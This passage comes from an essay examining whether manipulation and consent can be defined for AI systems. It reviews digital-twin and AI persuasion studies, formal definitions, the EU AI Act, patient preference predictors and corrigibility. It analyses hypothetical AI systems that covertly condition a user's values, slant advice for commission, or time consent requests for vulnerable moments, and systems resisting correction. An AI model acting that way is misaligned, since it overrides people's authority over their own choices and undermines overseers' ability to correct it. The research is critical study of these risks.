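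The hospital case falls between the two kinds of story, in which Jill's scientists either observe her brain or alter it directly. The hospital system predicts the manager's answer but also influences it, using true sentences that she understands. Her reasons affect what she decides, but the system has chosen which of them she thinks about first. The experiments give little indication of whether people would treat this as prediction or control.

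### Predicting and persuading real people

Researchers have tried to predict individuals' answers with "digital twins", language models given information about a person and asked to answer new questions as that person would. People don't always give the same answer twice, so some studies divide a twin's accuracy by how accurately the person repeats their own answers two weeks later. A score of 1 means that the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

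*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews the stronger results. Twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and 0.86 when they also had survey answers. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74, so the personal information added about 0.1. The interview twins predicted decisions in economic games less well than opinions, scoring 0.66. Twins built from surveys of 2,058 Americans scored about 0.88, or 0.72 before the correction for people's own inconsistency.

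A digital twin can be accurate overall and still be poor at predicting how individuals differ. Suppose a twin always gives the average answer. It will correctly predict that most people prefer holidays to dental appointments, but it can't identify the few who don't. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore measured, for each question, how closely the twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts across people. Personal information improved the predictions, but the correlation was still modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires. The models often stayed close to population averages. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but even it predicted individuals only in some cases.

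These studies tested predictions of people's answers to fixed questions. The hospital system must instead predict how the manager's answer would change with the wording. It doesn't need to know her well, however. If 90 per cent of managers approve after reading about the money and 20 per cent after reading about the patient, a system that always chose the first explanation would get, on average, 700 more approvals from 1,000 managers than one that always chose the second, even if it couldn't tell one manager from another. Average effects are easier to measure than individual ones, and advertisers already measure them by testing different versions of a message.

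AI systems can be more persuasive than people even without the precise predictions in the hospital example. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

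In the last experiment, AI systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. So the advantage extends beyond survey answers, although all the conversations were by text.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI systems replied almost at once with an average of 294. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and message length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Anything it could infer about its listener was not enough to beat those debaters without the extra material. Developers who watch only for detailed models of individual users could therefore miss this kind of influence. On the trickery account, such influence is not manipulation if the system's claims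 are accurate and give a fair picture, but a listener who receives nearly 300 words in reply to every message has little time to check them.

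## Can manipulation be defined so that the definition holds?

When prediction is exact, the features by which people recognise manipulation may not occur together, so a developer who wants to ban manipulation has to say which features matter. She might try to write a definition precise enough for a machine to apply. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth says such a definition would need to be a "true name", a mathematical formulation that keeps its intended meaning even when a powerful system searches hard for ways around it.

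### What a true name would have to do

Wentworth's example is electronic equipment that must not leak secrets through stray radio waves. Its designers might require zero correlation between the leaked signal and the signals inside. But suppose an internal signal takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the leaked signal is its square. The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the internal signal exactly. The designers should instead require zero mutual information,

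I(X; Y) = Σ p(*x*, *y*) log₂ [p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*))] = 0,

where X is the internal signal and Y the leaked one. In the example it is about 0.92 bits. If it were zero, no analysis of the leak could reveal anything, however clever the eavesdropper.

A commenter objected that nobody can build a real device with exactly zero mutual information, or confirm that they have. Wentworth replied that a formula can be slightly wrong as long as it is never badly wrong. If a system maximises a score that is always within ε of the true value, the true value of its choice will be within 2ε of the best possible. The danger comes from scores that are accurate in familiar cases and far off in others. A definition of manipulation would therefore have to stay accurate in conversations that nobody has had yet.

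People sometimes manage without a true name. Long before anyone proved it, cryptographers could see that the one-time pad, a cipher with a random key as long as the message, was secure. But Wentworth points out that people also got ciphers badly wrong many times, and that a flawed method of aligning an AI system might look fine at first. He would test a proposed true name by checking, in theory and in practice, whether anything that satisfies it also has the other properties people expect. The obvious test for a definition of manipulation is whether it distinguishes manipulation from good advice.

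### Four conversations

Suppose an AI assistant is helping a retired man to write his will. He cares most about children learning to read, and plans to leave his savings to a reading programme at his old school. Here are four things the assistant might do:

- It tells him an unwelcome fact: the programme closed last year. He is upset, and picks another reading charity.
- It compares two reading charities for him. Everything it tells him is true, but it dwells on the successes of one and the failures of the other, because its developer earns a commission from the first.
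- At his request, it teaches him what philosophers have written about animals, and argues openly for one of their views. He comes to care more about animals than about reading.
- For months it replies warmly when he mentions animals and flatly when he mentions children, in order to change what he cares about. He comes to care more about animals, and never notices why.

Most people would probably call the covert conditioning manipulative, but not the fact or the philosophy lesson. They would be less sure about the slanted comparison, but many would condemn it once they knew about the commission.

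### Comparing him with what he would have been

The alignment researcher Max Harms proposed a formula in 2024 that compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI system had done nothing. For a system that follows a policy π,

manipulation(π) = (1 + L) / S − 1.

L is how much less power the person has than he would have had if the system did nothing, or zero if he loses none. Power here means how much his actions affect whether he gets what he values. If a queen's servants read her face and bring her favourite dish whatever she orders, she has no power over her dinner. S measures how similar the probabilities of his holding various values are under π and under inaction. It runs from 0 to 1, and one way to calculate it is e^(−D), where D is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

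Suppose that if the assistant did nothing, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the man went on caring most about children and a 10 per cent chance that he came to care most about animals. The philosophy lesson makes the chances equal. Then

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51,

so S is 0.6, and the lesson scores 1/0.6 − 1 ≈ 0.67 if he loses no power. Conditioning that changed the probabilities by the same amount, again without any loss of power, would score exactly the same. The slanted comparison would probably score zero, because he still values what he did before and knows more about the charities than if the assistant had stayed silent.

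Harms calls this formula a stopgap and says it discourages a system from discussing even the history of philosophy. A commenter pointed out that it also discourages a system from protecting people. If a fraudster would change the man's values unless the assistant intervened, the assistant gets a worse score for stopping the fraudster. Harms agreed and suggested comparing the system's behaviour with a single moment of inaction, which would let the system act on a request for protection.

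Byrnes objected that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that his formula concerns terminal values, meaning what a person wants for its own sake. A system may tell someone that a shop is closed, because this changes only their plan to go there. It should not tell them harrowing stories that change how much they care about pigs, even if every story is true. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but he still has no idea how to give an AI system such an abstract motive.

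The distinction is also hard to apply to the will. The man may value reading for its own sake or because he thinks it gives children better lives. If he learns that it doesn't give them better lives, even he may not know whether he has changed his plan or his values.

A different comparison uses what the man would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An influence is then manipulation if

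d(after, ideal) > d(before, ideal),

where d measures how far his views are from those conclusions, and it is advice if it brings him closer. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doubts that reflection has one well-defined result, or that people would all like the result. Even if it did, the definition would ignore how someone's views change. If reflection would have led the man to care more about animals, the covert conditioning counts as good advice.

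A commenter on Byrnes's essay described, with low confidence, a variant from the Alignment Research Center, a research group. The system considers every action it could take and the people the man might become after each. It takes an action only if those future selves approve of it on the whole. An overwhelmingly persuasive advertisement for paperclips would fail this test, because the one self who saw it would be outnumbered by others who could ask what it led to. But someone has to decide how much each future self counts. If a single powerful experience would lead the man to care about animals, and nothing would reverse the change, whether the system may give him that experience depends on how much weight the selves who had it receive.

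### Limits on aims and on effects

A system could also be indifferent to what people end up wanting. Its score would then satisfy

U(*m*, *w*) = U(*m*, *w*′)

for any message *m* and any wants *w* and *w*′ that the listener might have afterwards. This correctly forbids the slanted comparison and the conditioning, since the assistant chose both for their effect on the man's wants. It allows the fact. But it also forbids the philosophy lesson, because the assistant is trying to convince him of something that will affect what he wants. This is close to Byrnes's reason for rejecting indifference, that a good explainer has to care what the listener ends up believing.

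One commenter suggested a compromise in which the system tries to make people understand its evidence and arguments but doesn't aim for them to reach a particular conclusion. That would permit a lesson that covered the arguments fairly. It would still forbid the system from openly taking a side, which human teachers often do without manipulating anyone.

Some alignment researchers would limit a system's impact, reasoning that changing a person's goals usually has large consequences. But the size of the consequences does not distinguish good influence from bad. When the man learns that the reading programme has closed, he redirects all his savings. A strict limit would therefore forbid the assistant to tell him about the closure, while a loose one would allow the conditioning if he had little money to leave.

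Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well the system itself could pursue a range of goals. None of the four conversations has to change this ability much, so the penalty would miss the conditioning unless the assistant gained a lasting hold over the man. A developer could instead try to protect the man's options. But after the conditioning he is still just as free to leave his money to a reading charity, although he no longer wants to. Byrnes objects that such measures treat people's choices as free and leave out what causes them.

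### Judging a change in advance

The alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a definition of agency that depends on the observer's ignorance. Something is a "Vingean agent" for a given observer if the observer can predict its results better than the actions that lead to them. For example, a novice watching a chess grandmaster can predict that the grandmaster will win, but not which moves he will make. Manipulation might then be whatever destroys this kind of agency.

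Byrnes replies that if someone brainwashed him into wanting paperclips, he would still be a Vingean agent as long as he made them by a clever enough plan. The man in our example would still pursue his new aim by means that most observers could not predict, so the conditioning would not count as manipulation. To an assistant that predicted his every step, however, he would not have been an agent even before the conditioning.

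In the comments, Demski offered what he considers a better handle on the problem. He starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which in its standard form is

P_now(A | P_later(A) = *x*) = *x*.

If a person learned that he would later give a claim A a probability of *x*, he should give it that probability now, unless he doesn't trust his later opinion, for example because he expects to be drunk. Demski calls a change of opinion legitimate if the person can trust the new opinion beforehand, and illegitimate otherwise. Many people know that taking heroin would make them want more, and refuse it because they don't accept that change as legitimate.

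The man would probably trust opinions he formed in an open philosophy lesson, but not those formed through months of conditioning or a comparison slanted to earn commission. This matches the everyday judgement in all four conversations. However, it works because he can assess a process that someone has fully described to him, and if the assistant gives the description, it can slant that too. Demski says that his terms only label the difference, and he expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values. He also accepts that agency in his sense disappears for an observer with unlimited powers of thought.

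### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four elements found in existing definitions of manipulation and how researchers could measure each one. It does not propose a single formula.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can show this in a causal influence diagram, which has arrows from the system's decisions to their effects and from those effects to its reward. If the assistant's wording affects the man's opinion of a charity, and his opinion affects the assistant's reward, the diagram has a path through his opinion and the incentive exists. However, a system may never act on an incentive, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. Carroll and colleagues also warn that an AI system may not distinguish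 between a person's beliefs, that person's preferences and the system itself as people do, so its planning might not look like planning to influence a mind, even if it has that result.

The paper counts a behaviour as intended if researchers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. Under one proposed test, a system intends an action if it chose it over alternatives and expected it to serve its goals at least as well as any of them. To apply the test, researchers need to know what the system expects and values, which is hard to find out for a language model. If the definition of manipulation left out intent, a system that did something harmful once while trying actions at random would count as manipulative.

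Covertness is the extent to which a person doesn't know how a system is trying to influence him. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. People who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The idea remains popular, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from him. This definition classifies all four conversations correctly, but it is unclear how much the man has to know before an influence stops being covert. He might know that the assistant earns a commission but not realise which sentences it affected, or know that it runs on an AI model but not how its developers trained it. Researchers can't always find out what he knew by asking him, because the question may make him suspect an influence he hadn't noticed.

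The paper considers testing for harm by whether someone would have been better off overall without the action, which again requires a baseline. To judge whether a recommender system has harmed its users, researchers must decide whether to compare it with random recommendations, a competitor's system or no platform at all. If the definition did not require harm, almost any intended influence would count as manipulation, including a program that orders exercises so that pupils learn mathematics faster.

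In the table below, "all four ingredients" is the strict rule that an influence counts as manipulation only if it has all four. "Wrong" marks a clear disagreement with the probable everyday judgement in the first row.

| Is it manipulation? | Unwelcome fact | Slanted comparison | Philosophy lesson | Covert conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday judgement | no | probably yes | no | yes |
| Values differ from those under inaction | no | no (wrong) | yes (wrong) | yes |
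| Further from ideal reflection | no | depends on the charities | depends on the new aim | depends on the new aim |
| System aims at what he ends up wanting | no | yes | yes (wrong) | yes |
| Large impact | yes (wrong) | yes | yes (wrong) | yes |
| Large change in the system's own abilities | no | no (wrong) | no | no (wrong) |
| Loss of Vingean agency | no | no (wrong) | no | no (wrong) |
| Illegitimate by his own standards | no | yes | no | yes |
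| All four ingredients | no | only if harmful | no | only if harmful |

Demski's notion of legitimacy does best, but it also relies most directly on the man's own judgement. The strict rule might do as well if losing control over one's own mind always counts as harm, but then someone has to decide when a person has lost that control. The measures of impact, ability and agency require less judgement about good and bad influence, but each leads to at least two clear mistakes.

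### Is there a true name to find?

After reviewing most of these candidates, Byrnes guesses that manipulation has no true name, or at least none that would help align an AI system. He reaches the same conclusion about empowerment, corrigibility and responsibility. Game theory doesn't help him either, because it usually takes people's ultimate goals as given, and he needs to separate good ways of changing them from bad ones.

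Several commenters thought Byrnes was blaming the everyday belief in free will for too much. One pointed out that engineers can describe a device as controlling something when it pushes an error towards zero, which gives "wanting" a meaning physicists could accept. Another described deception, without mentioning free will, as saying something that predictably gives someone false beliefs, which they then act on in a way that serves the speaker. Byrnes agreed that well-defined concepts can overlap with confused ones. He had discussed free will mainly to show that a true name might not exist. He thinks "manipulation" may not refer to anything real, whereas "sock" clearly does, even without a mathematical definition.

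His pessimism therefore rests largely on the failure of the definitions tried so far, which is weak evidence that nobody will find a better one. Wentworth argues that the parts of a mind must not take each other over, and he guesses that different general intelligences would arrive at the same way of preventing this. His argument gives some reason to think that a better definition exists.

Another commenter defended the argument with the example of someone trying to get food. He might set a reminder to buy some, but he would never consider making himself vomit to get hungrier and buy more. Both plans would influence his future self, but something in his mind allows only the first.

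Byrnes thinks people avoid such plans by keeping their larger aim in mind, and that when they lose sight of it, they later notice they have failed and learn from the failure. The only lesson he finds for AI is that a system should keep its supervisor's preferences in mind and drop ideas that would bother her, but a system that did this could still gradually change what bothers her.

Even if Wentworth is right, the solution might not suit people. A process planning a shopping trip has a fixed task and works well if nothing overwrites that task. A rule against overwriting people's goals would resemble Harms's formula and would also forbid the philosophy lesson. Byrnes makes the related point that an AI system whose only goal is paperclips would resist manipulation simply to keep that goal, whereas people are still discovering what they want and object to some ways of influencing that discovery.

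### The European ban

The European Union has had to regulate manipulation without a definition that reliably holds in new situations. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the bans in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system also impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

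The EU AI Act does not define "manipulative". While legislators were still negotiating the text, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed using incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposefully manipulative techniques. It treated covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), issued in draft in February and dated 29 July in the final version, do not treat prediction as manipulation in itself. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, they describe advertising based on a user's preferences as "not inherently manipulative" as long as it doesn't use the forbidden techniques to subvert people's autonomy or exploit their vulnerabilities. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission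 Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives personalised recommendations from transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion. Systems that predict emotional responses are less clearly safe, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* advises marketing firms to evaluate them carefully.

The hospital system can predict that its manager will approve a closure nine times in ten if it mentions the money saved first. It tells her nothing false and uses no subliminal technique. If it showed her its predictions, its influence would look much like lawful persuasion, even if she remained just as likely to approve. Without that disclosure, a court would have to decide whether ordering true sentences for their effect is a purposefully manipulative technique.

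The court would also have to determine what she would otherwise have decided. If the system had stayed silent, the proposal would have lapsed, so any explanation that led her to approve it would have changed the outcome. If the system had gone through the effects ward by ward, she would have approved the proposal a little more than half the time. The Act therefore depends on a baseline, as Harms's formula does.

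The requirement of significant harm removes many doubtful cases. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Arthur Cox notes that harm to other people counts too, so in the hospital case, harm to patients who waited longer for urgent drugs could count. Whether harm is significant depends partly on how severe it is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. But conditioning the man writing his will might be lawful if he was content with his new aim and nobody suffered much from it. The Act is meant to stop dangerous products, so a developer who wants an assistant that never manipulates anyone needs a stricter rule.

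Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the ban requires case-by-case assessment and that the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what it means. A gap in the definition can therefore stay open until somebody brings a case. That delay may be tolerable when a company runs one advertising campaign at a time, but an AI system that chooses its words by their predicted effect could use the gap in millions of conversations before a court rules on any of them.

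## What becomes of consent when the answer is known in advance?

The EU's ban on manipulation protects people's ability to make an informed decision. Doctors, researchers and courts protect it in an older way, by requiring consent. Ethicists usually set four conditions for valid consent. The person must have the capacity to decide, which someone in a delirium lacks. Whoever asks must disclose the facts that matter, such as the risks of an operation, and the person must understand them. She must also agree voluntarily, so a yes at gunpoint does not count.

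A person who consents shows what she wants and exercises her authority to permit it. Pozen and Levinson (2026) describe how much of American law depends on this exercise of authority: consent separates a binding contract from a mere promise, and a neighbourly visit from a trespass. *Commonsense Consent* (2020), by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, cites a 1914 New York ruling that a surgeon who operates without a patient's consent commits an assault. A Michigan judge of the same period told a jury that it made no difference how successful the operation was or how much the patient needed it.

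Suppose a surgeon has a program that predicts his patients' answers perfectly. It predicts that a woman would agree to a small second operation, so he performs it while she is under anaesthetic for the first, although he could have asked her that morning. He knows what she wants as well as if she had told him, but she has not permitted the second operation, just as a perfect forecast of an election does not put the winner in office.

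If a surgeon may always rely on a program that perfectly predicts his patients' answers, the patients will never decide anything about their surgery. This is a problem for the view that asking is only a way of finding out, and so is unnecessary when the prediction is perfect. People do sometimes act on a predicted yes, as when a woman borrows her neighbour's ladder while he is out because she knows he won't mind. But little is at stake with a ladder, and the neighbour can object when he comes home.

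### A predictor for patients who cannot speak

Predictions of what a person would choose are more useful when nobody can ask them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. Doctors revive her, but lack of oxygen has damaged her brain, and months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

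In many countries, when a patient cannot decide for herself, the relative or other surrogate who decides for her must use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A predictor can help only to answer the question.

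The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor that would use public surveys about hypothetical treatments to estimate what someone of S's age and background would want. Critics objected that the preferences of most young women are not S's own reasons for wanting anything. Earp and his co-authors, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4.

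The P4's developers would start with a large language model and collect material about S, such as emails, social media posts, health records and any answers she had given to medical questionnaires. They would need permission from S, given in advance, or from her surrogate. They would then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on this material so that its answers reflected her views. They could give her medical records more weight than her shopping history by training the model on those records more often. Doctors would describe her condition to the P4 and ask what she would want. It would also estimate how certain she would be and how much say she would want her family to have.

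Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) add in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that the model could give reasons that people can check. For instance, it might cite an old email, written after a friend's father had a stroke, in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

### How accurate would it have to be?

The main alternative to the P4 is to ask relatives, who often guess wrong. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review, reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68 per cent. Doctors most need to know what the patient wanted when it is medically unclear which treatment is best, and Earp and colleagues describe relatives' accuracy in those cases as only slightly better than chance.

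Two critics of the P4, Starke and Jox, helped to build and test a simpler predictor. The study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). One model used demographic facts, another information likely to be in health records, and a third more detail about the person's preferences. All three predicted the answers better than the participants' partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent.

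That may be only a small improvement on answering yes for everyone. In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation is associated with higher preferences*, which draws on the same Swiss survey programme, 65.2 per cent of older adults wanted CPR. If the two samples were alike, always answering yes would be right about 65 per cent of the time.

The same study found that only 9.3 per cent of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving CPR outside hospital, and that those who overestimated it were more likely to want CPR. A program that predicted their answers perfectly would reproduce this mistake by predicting a yes from people who lacked the understanding that consent requires.

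Replying to a critic, Schwan, Earp and other proposers of the P4 accept that the program should find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if a fear of needles would have made him refuse it. This makes the P4 harder to test, because researchers usually check such predictions against what competent people say they would choose in hypothetical cases. A program that corrected for people's fears and mistakes would score worse on that test, and it is unclear how anyone would show that its corrections were right.

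By April 2026 nobody had completed and formally tested a P4 built on a language model. Its proposers are encouraged by the interview-based digital twins, which scored about 85 per cent on a general survey, and say that similar accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the twins' score is adjusted for people's own inconsistency and the usual figures for surrogates are not, so the comparison overstates the twins' advantage.

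Other researchers have tested GPT-4 on synthetic patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 received some of the choices that each of 50 synthetic cancer patients had made between two treatments, and had to predict the others. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* used 605 synthetic kidney patients, whose choices came from a statistical model fitted to real patients' choices. Success on such data would show that a language model can recover a consistent set of trade-offs from a few examples, but S's emails may not reflect consistent trade-offs.

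### Accuracy and authority

Some critics would object even to an accurate P4. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (BMJ, 2024), Annoni argues that respecting someone's autonomy is more than delivering the "right" treatment. He thinks better reasons for building predictors are that they could honour a patient's individuality and relieve the people who have to decide. A correct prediction serves only one of the two functions of consent. It tells the doctors what S would have wanted, but S has still not authorised anything.

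Earp and colleagues can accept much of this, because they want the P4 to advise surrogates and doctors, who would remain responsible for the decision. The surrogate would still give permission, using the program's output as evidence. They argue that even a P4 no more accurate than relatives would help patients who have no relatives, and might ease the burden on the families of those who do.

The division may be hard to maintain in a hospital. In a 2024 editorial, *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that a family facing a painful choice will find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. If families nearly always follow the program, it effectively makes the decision even though they sign the form. The P4's proposers reply that families could decline to use it and should receive counselling on what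 its output means.

S might also have wanted her husband to decide, even if she knew that a computer would guess her wishes more accurately. A P4 could detect that preference, but respecting it would mean giving his judgement priority over the program's prediction about her treatment.

Another suggestion, from Ballantyne and Style, is to have the P4 draft an advance directive while the patient is still competent, so that she can correct or approve it. Her approval would be actual consent, given in advance, and the prediction would only have saved her some writing. She would still need to understand what she was approving, and a convincing draft might make her less likely to think it through.

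### When people count a deceived yes

Most people do not seem to use the standard account of consent. Sommers gave American adults short stories in which someone agrees to a proposal only because of a lie. In one, a patient will have elective ankle surgery only if his insurance covers it. The surgeon knows it doesn't but says it does, and the patient agrees. On the standard account, he has not consented. Participants rated how far each person had consented, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much).

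| The lie | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| A married man tells a woman who refuses to sleep with married men that he is single | 100 | 77 |
| A surgeon says that insurance will pay for an operation | 97 | 67 |
| Police looking for illegal guns say that they are looking for drugs | 58 | 82 |
| A researcher misstates the purpose of a study | 51 | 73 |
| A seller says that a house has no termites | 48 | 73 |

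Participants thought the liars had acted wrongly, and rated the married man's behaviour an average of 85 out of 100 for wrongness. A nationally representative sample also mostly saw consent in all five situations.

Sommers tested whether participants meant only that the person had said yes. In the test, 111 people read about a woman who agreed to sex either because a man lied about being married or because he threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret. She said yes in both versions, but the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat.

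In another experiment, with 101 participants, a surgeon removes a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for something else. In one version, she has refused the operation because her insurance won't pay. In the other, she has agreed to it after he lied about the insurance. The average rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie, and participants thought the surgeon who had lied deserved less punishment for operating. This suggests that they gave some moral weight to the patient's agreement even though she had been deceived. But 42 is below the midpoint of the scale, and 60 per cent of those who read about the lie would still have found the surgeon liable for battery, compared with 69 per cent of those who read about the refusal. The difference in liability judgements was not statistically significant.

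Some lies did defeat consent. When a man got into a woman's bed by posing as his twin brother, her boyfriend, the average consent rating was only 26. Sommers considered whether this was because the lie mattered more to the victim or because it changed what the act was. She separated the two explanations in an experiment with 604 people. In one story, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students. He cares a lot about whether they learn something and little about which part of his body the professor examines. Participants recognised this, yet thought a lie about the body part undermined his consent more than a lie about whether the students would learn.

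This explanation may be circular unless researchers can identify the essence of an act without asking about consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, tried two linguistic tests of how people describe actions. The "by" test predicted judgements of consent, but the other, based on what someone was "basically doing", did not.

An instruction to extend the ordinary concept of consent to new cases could therefore refer to either the concept that most people apply or the one that ethicists defend and courts often enforce. Suppose a hospital asks a woman to let it train a P4 on her emails. She agrees on condition that it deletes them afterwards, and the hospital falsely promises to do so. On the everyday view she has probably consented, because she agreed to have a P4 trained on her emails. On the ethicists' view she has not, because the hospital lied about deleting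 them. Both concepts give an answer, so this is divergence rather than indeterminacy, though here the divergence is between people who use different concepts.

An AI system trained on the public's judgements would probably learn the everyday concept, and its developer might not learn of the difference from complaints. Sommers warns that people who hold the everyday view may not complain when someone deceives them, because they think they gave up the right to. She does not argue that the law should follow public opinion. Her participants gave first reactions to short stories, and some might revise them after considering what consent is for.

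### A system that chooses when to ask

The P4 is for patients who can't answer. Suppose that a patient can, and that a hospital's AI system predicts his answer and also decides when and how to ask. The system is recruiting for a trial of a heart drug. There is an 80 per cent chance that he will agree if it asks him in the evening after a painful day, and a 35 per cent chance if it asks the next morning, when his daughter is visiting. It asks in the evening. Everything it tells him is true, and he agrees.

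Capacity is still well defined. A doctor can check whether the patient is able to follow the information, weigh it and state a choice. But pain and tiredness may leave him barely above the minimum capacity required, and a system that gets more agreements from tired patients will tend to ask at such moments. The hospital could require more than the minimum for a decision that can wait until morning.

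Disclosure is well defined too, because an auditor can check the conversation against a list of facts that the hospital must mention, though the system can mention every fact and still choose among truthful ways to frame them. Understanding is harder to measure, but a nurse can ask the patient to explain the trial in his own words. A good predictor could even help by finding when and how to explain the trial so that he is best informed.

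Voluntariness is only partly well defined. Anyone can check that the system has not threatened him, but it is much less clear whether it has controlled his choice by choosing the evening for the conversation. People judge such pressure poorly even when no predictor is involved. *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) describes two laboratory experiments in which 209 people received a highly intrusive request. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, almost all of them handed over their phones for a search, far more than outside observers would have expected from their own view of what was reasonable. A hospital committee that read the transcript might likewise see no pressure in it.

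The hospital could remove some of the doubt by asking everyone for consent at the same time, say ten o'clock on the morning after admission. The system might still correctly predict the patient's answer, but it would not have chosen the time to get that answer. His answer would then be as voluntary as it would have been without the prediction.

The hospital would also need a rule about asking again. Suppose that he has a 35 per cent chance of agreeing each time and that his answers are independent. If the system can ask up to five times and stops at the first yes, the chance that he joins the trial is

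1 − 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.88.

Each request could meet all four conditions by itself, but his refusals would hardly count, because he could be asked again after each one and a single yes would be final.

His case also shows a limit of even perfect prediction. If he would certainly agree in the evening and certainly refuse in the morning, the system can predict both answers, but neither shows which one he would stand by. He keeps his authority even if that is never settled, because he can still refuse, or withdraw from the trial later. For that protection to work, someone other than the system should decide when to remind him that he can withdraw.

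## Can an AI ask people about hard cases, or extend the concepts itself?

The patient in the drug trial kept his authority because he could still refuse. Developers might hope to handle hard cases of manipulation or consent similarly, by having an AI system ask the people concerned when it is unsure whether a concept applies, and go by their answer. Nobody would then have to write a definition. But the system already needs some understanding of manipulation to recognise when to ask and to put the question fairly.

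### Systems that help people correct them

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an influential case for relying on people's corrections. He uses "corrigible" broadly, for a system that stops when its overseer presses the off-switch, keeps her informed, helps her find out whether she built the right system, and helps her work out what she wants. He doesn't think this requires a special mechanism. If a system acts on what she wants it to do now, and she wants it to stop when she presses the off-switch, it stops.

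He contrasts this with a system that pursues its overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. If its idea of those values differs slightly from hers, it has a reason to resist her when she tries to correct the difference.

Christiano argues that a system can be corrigible without understanding its overseer very well. A rough model of her is enough to predict that she doesn't want it to lie, so if it is considering an action because it would mislead her, it should easily predict that she would object. Yudkowsky suggested that this prediction only seems easy to humans. Christiano replied that recognising a deception is easier than devising one, so a system clever enough to deceive her could also tell that it was doing so. This is a good answer about lies, but it is less helpful in the care-home case, where the assistant can predict exactly what effect its opening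 sentence will have and still not know whether the woman would object.

Christiano also expects errors to shrink as AI systems design their successors. A system would normally pass on its own goals, including any mistakes in them. A corrigible system would instead try to give its successor a better approximation of its overseer's preferences, because that is what she wants. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, because systems that start anywhere inside it should move towards acceptable behaviour. If he is right, developers need only a concept of manipulation that is good enough to start a system inside the basin.

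Jeremy Gillen disputes the picture in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He describes it as an abstract account of what engineers do when they test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. They need a corrigible system for this because another kind would have reason to interfere. They also have to notice the problem, which is harder with manipulation than with most faults. Suppose a system misclassifies 20 per cent of cases, and people can recognise only half of these mistakes. If each round of correction removes half of the recognisable ones, the error rate after *n* rounds is

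10 + 10 × 0.5ⁿ per cent.

It falls to about 10.3 per cent after five rounds and never goes below 10. The woman choosing a care home will not report a mistake if she never learns why the assistant began with her father's garden.

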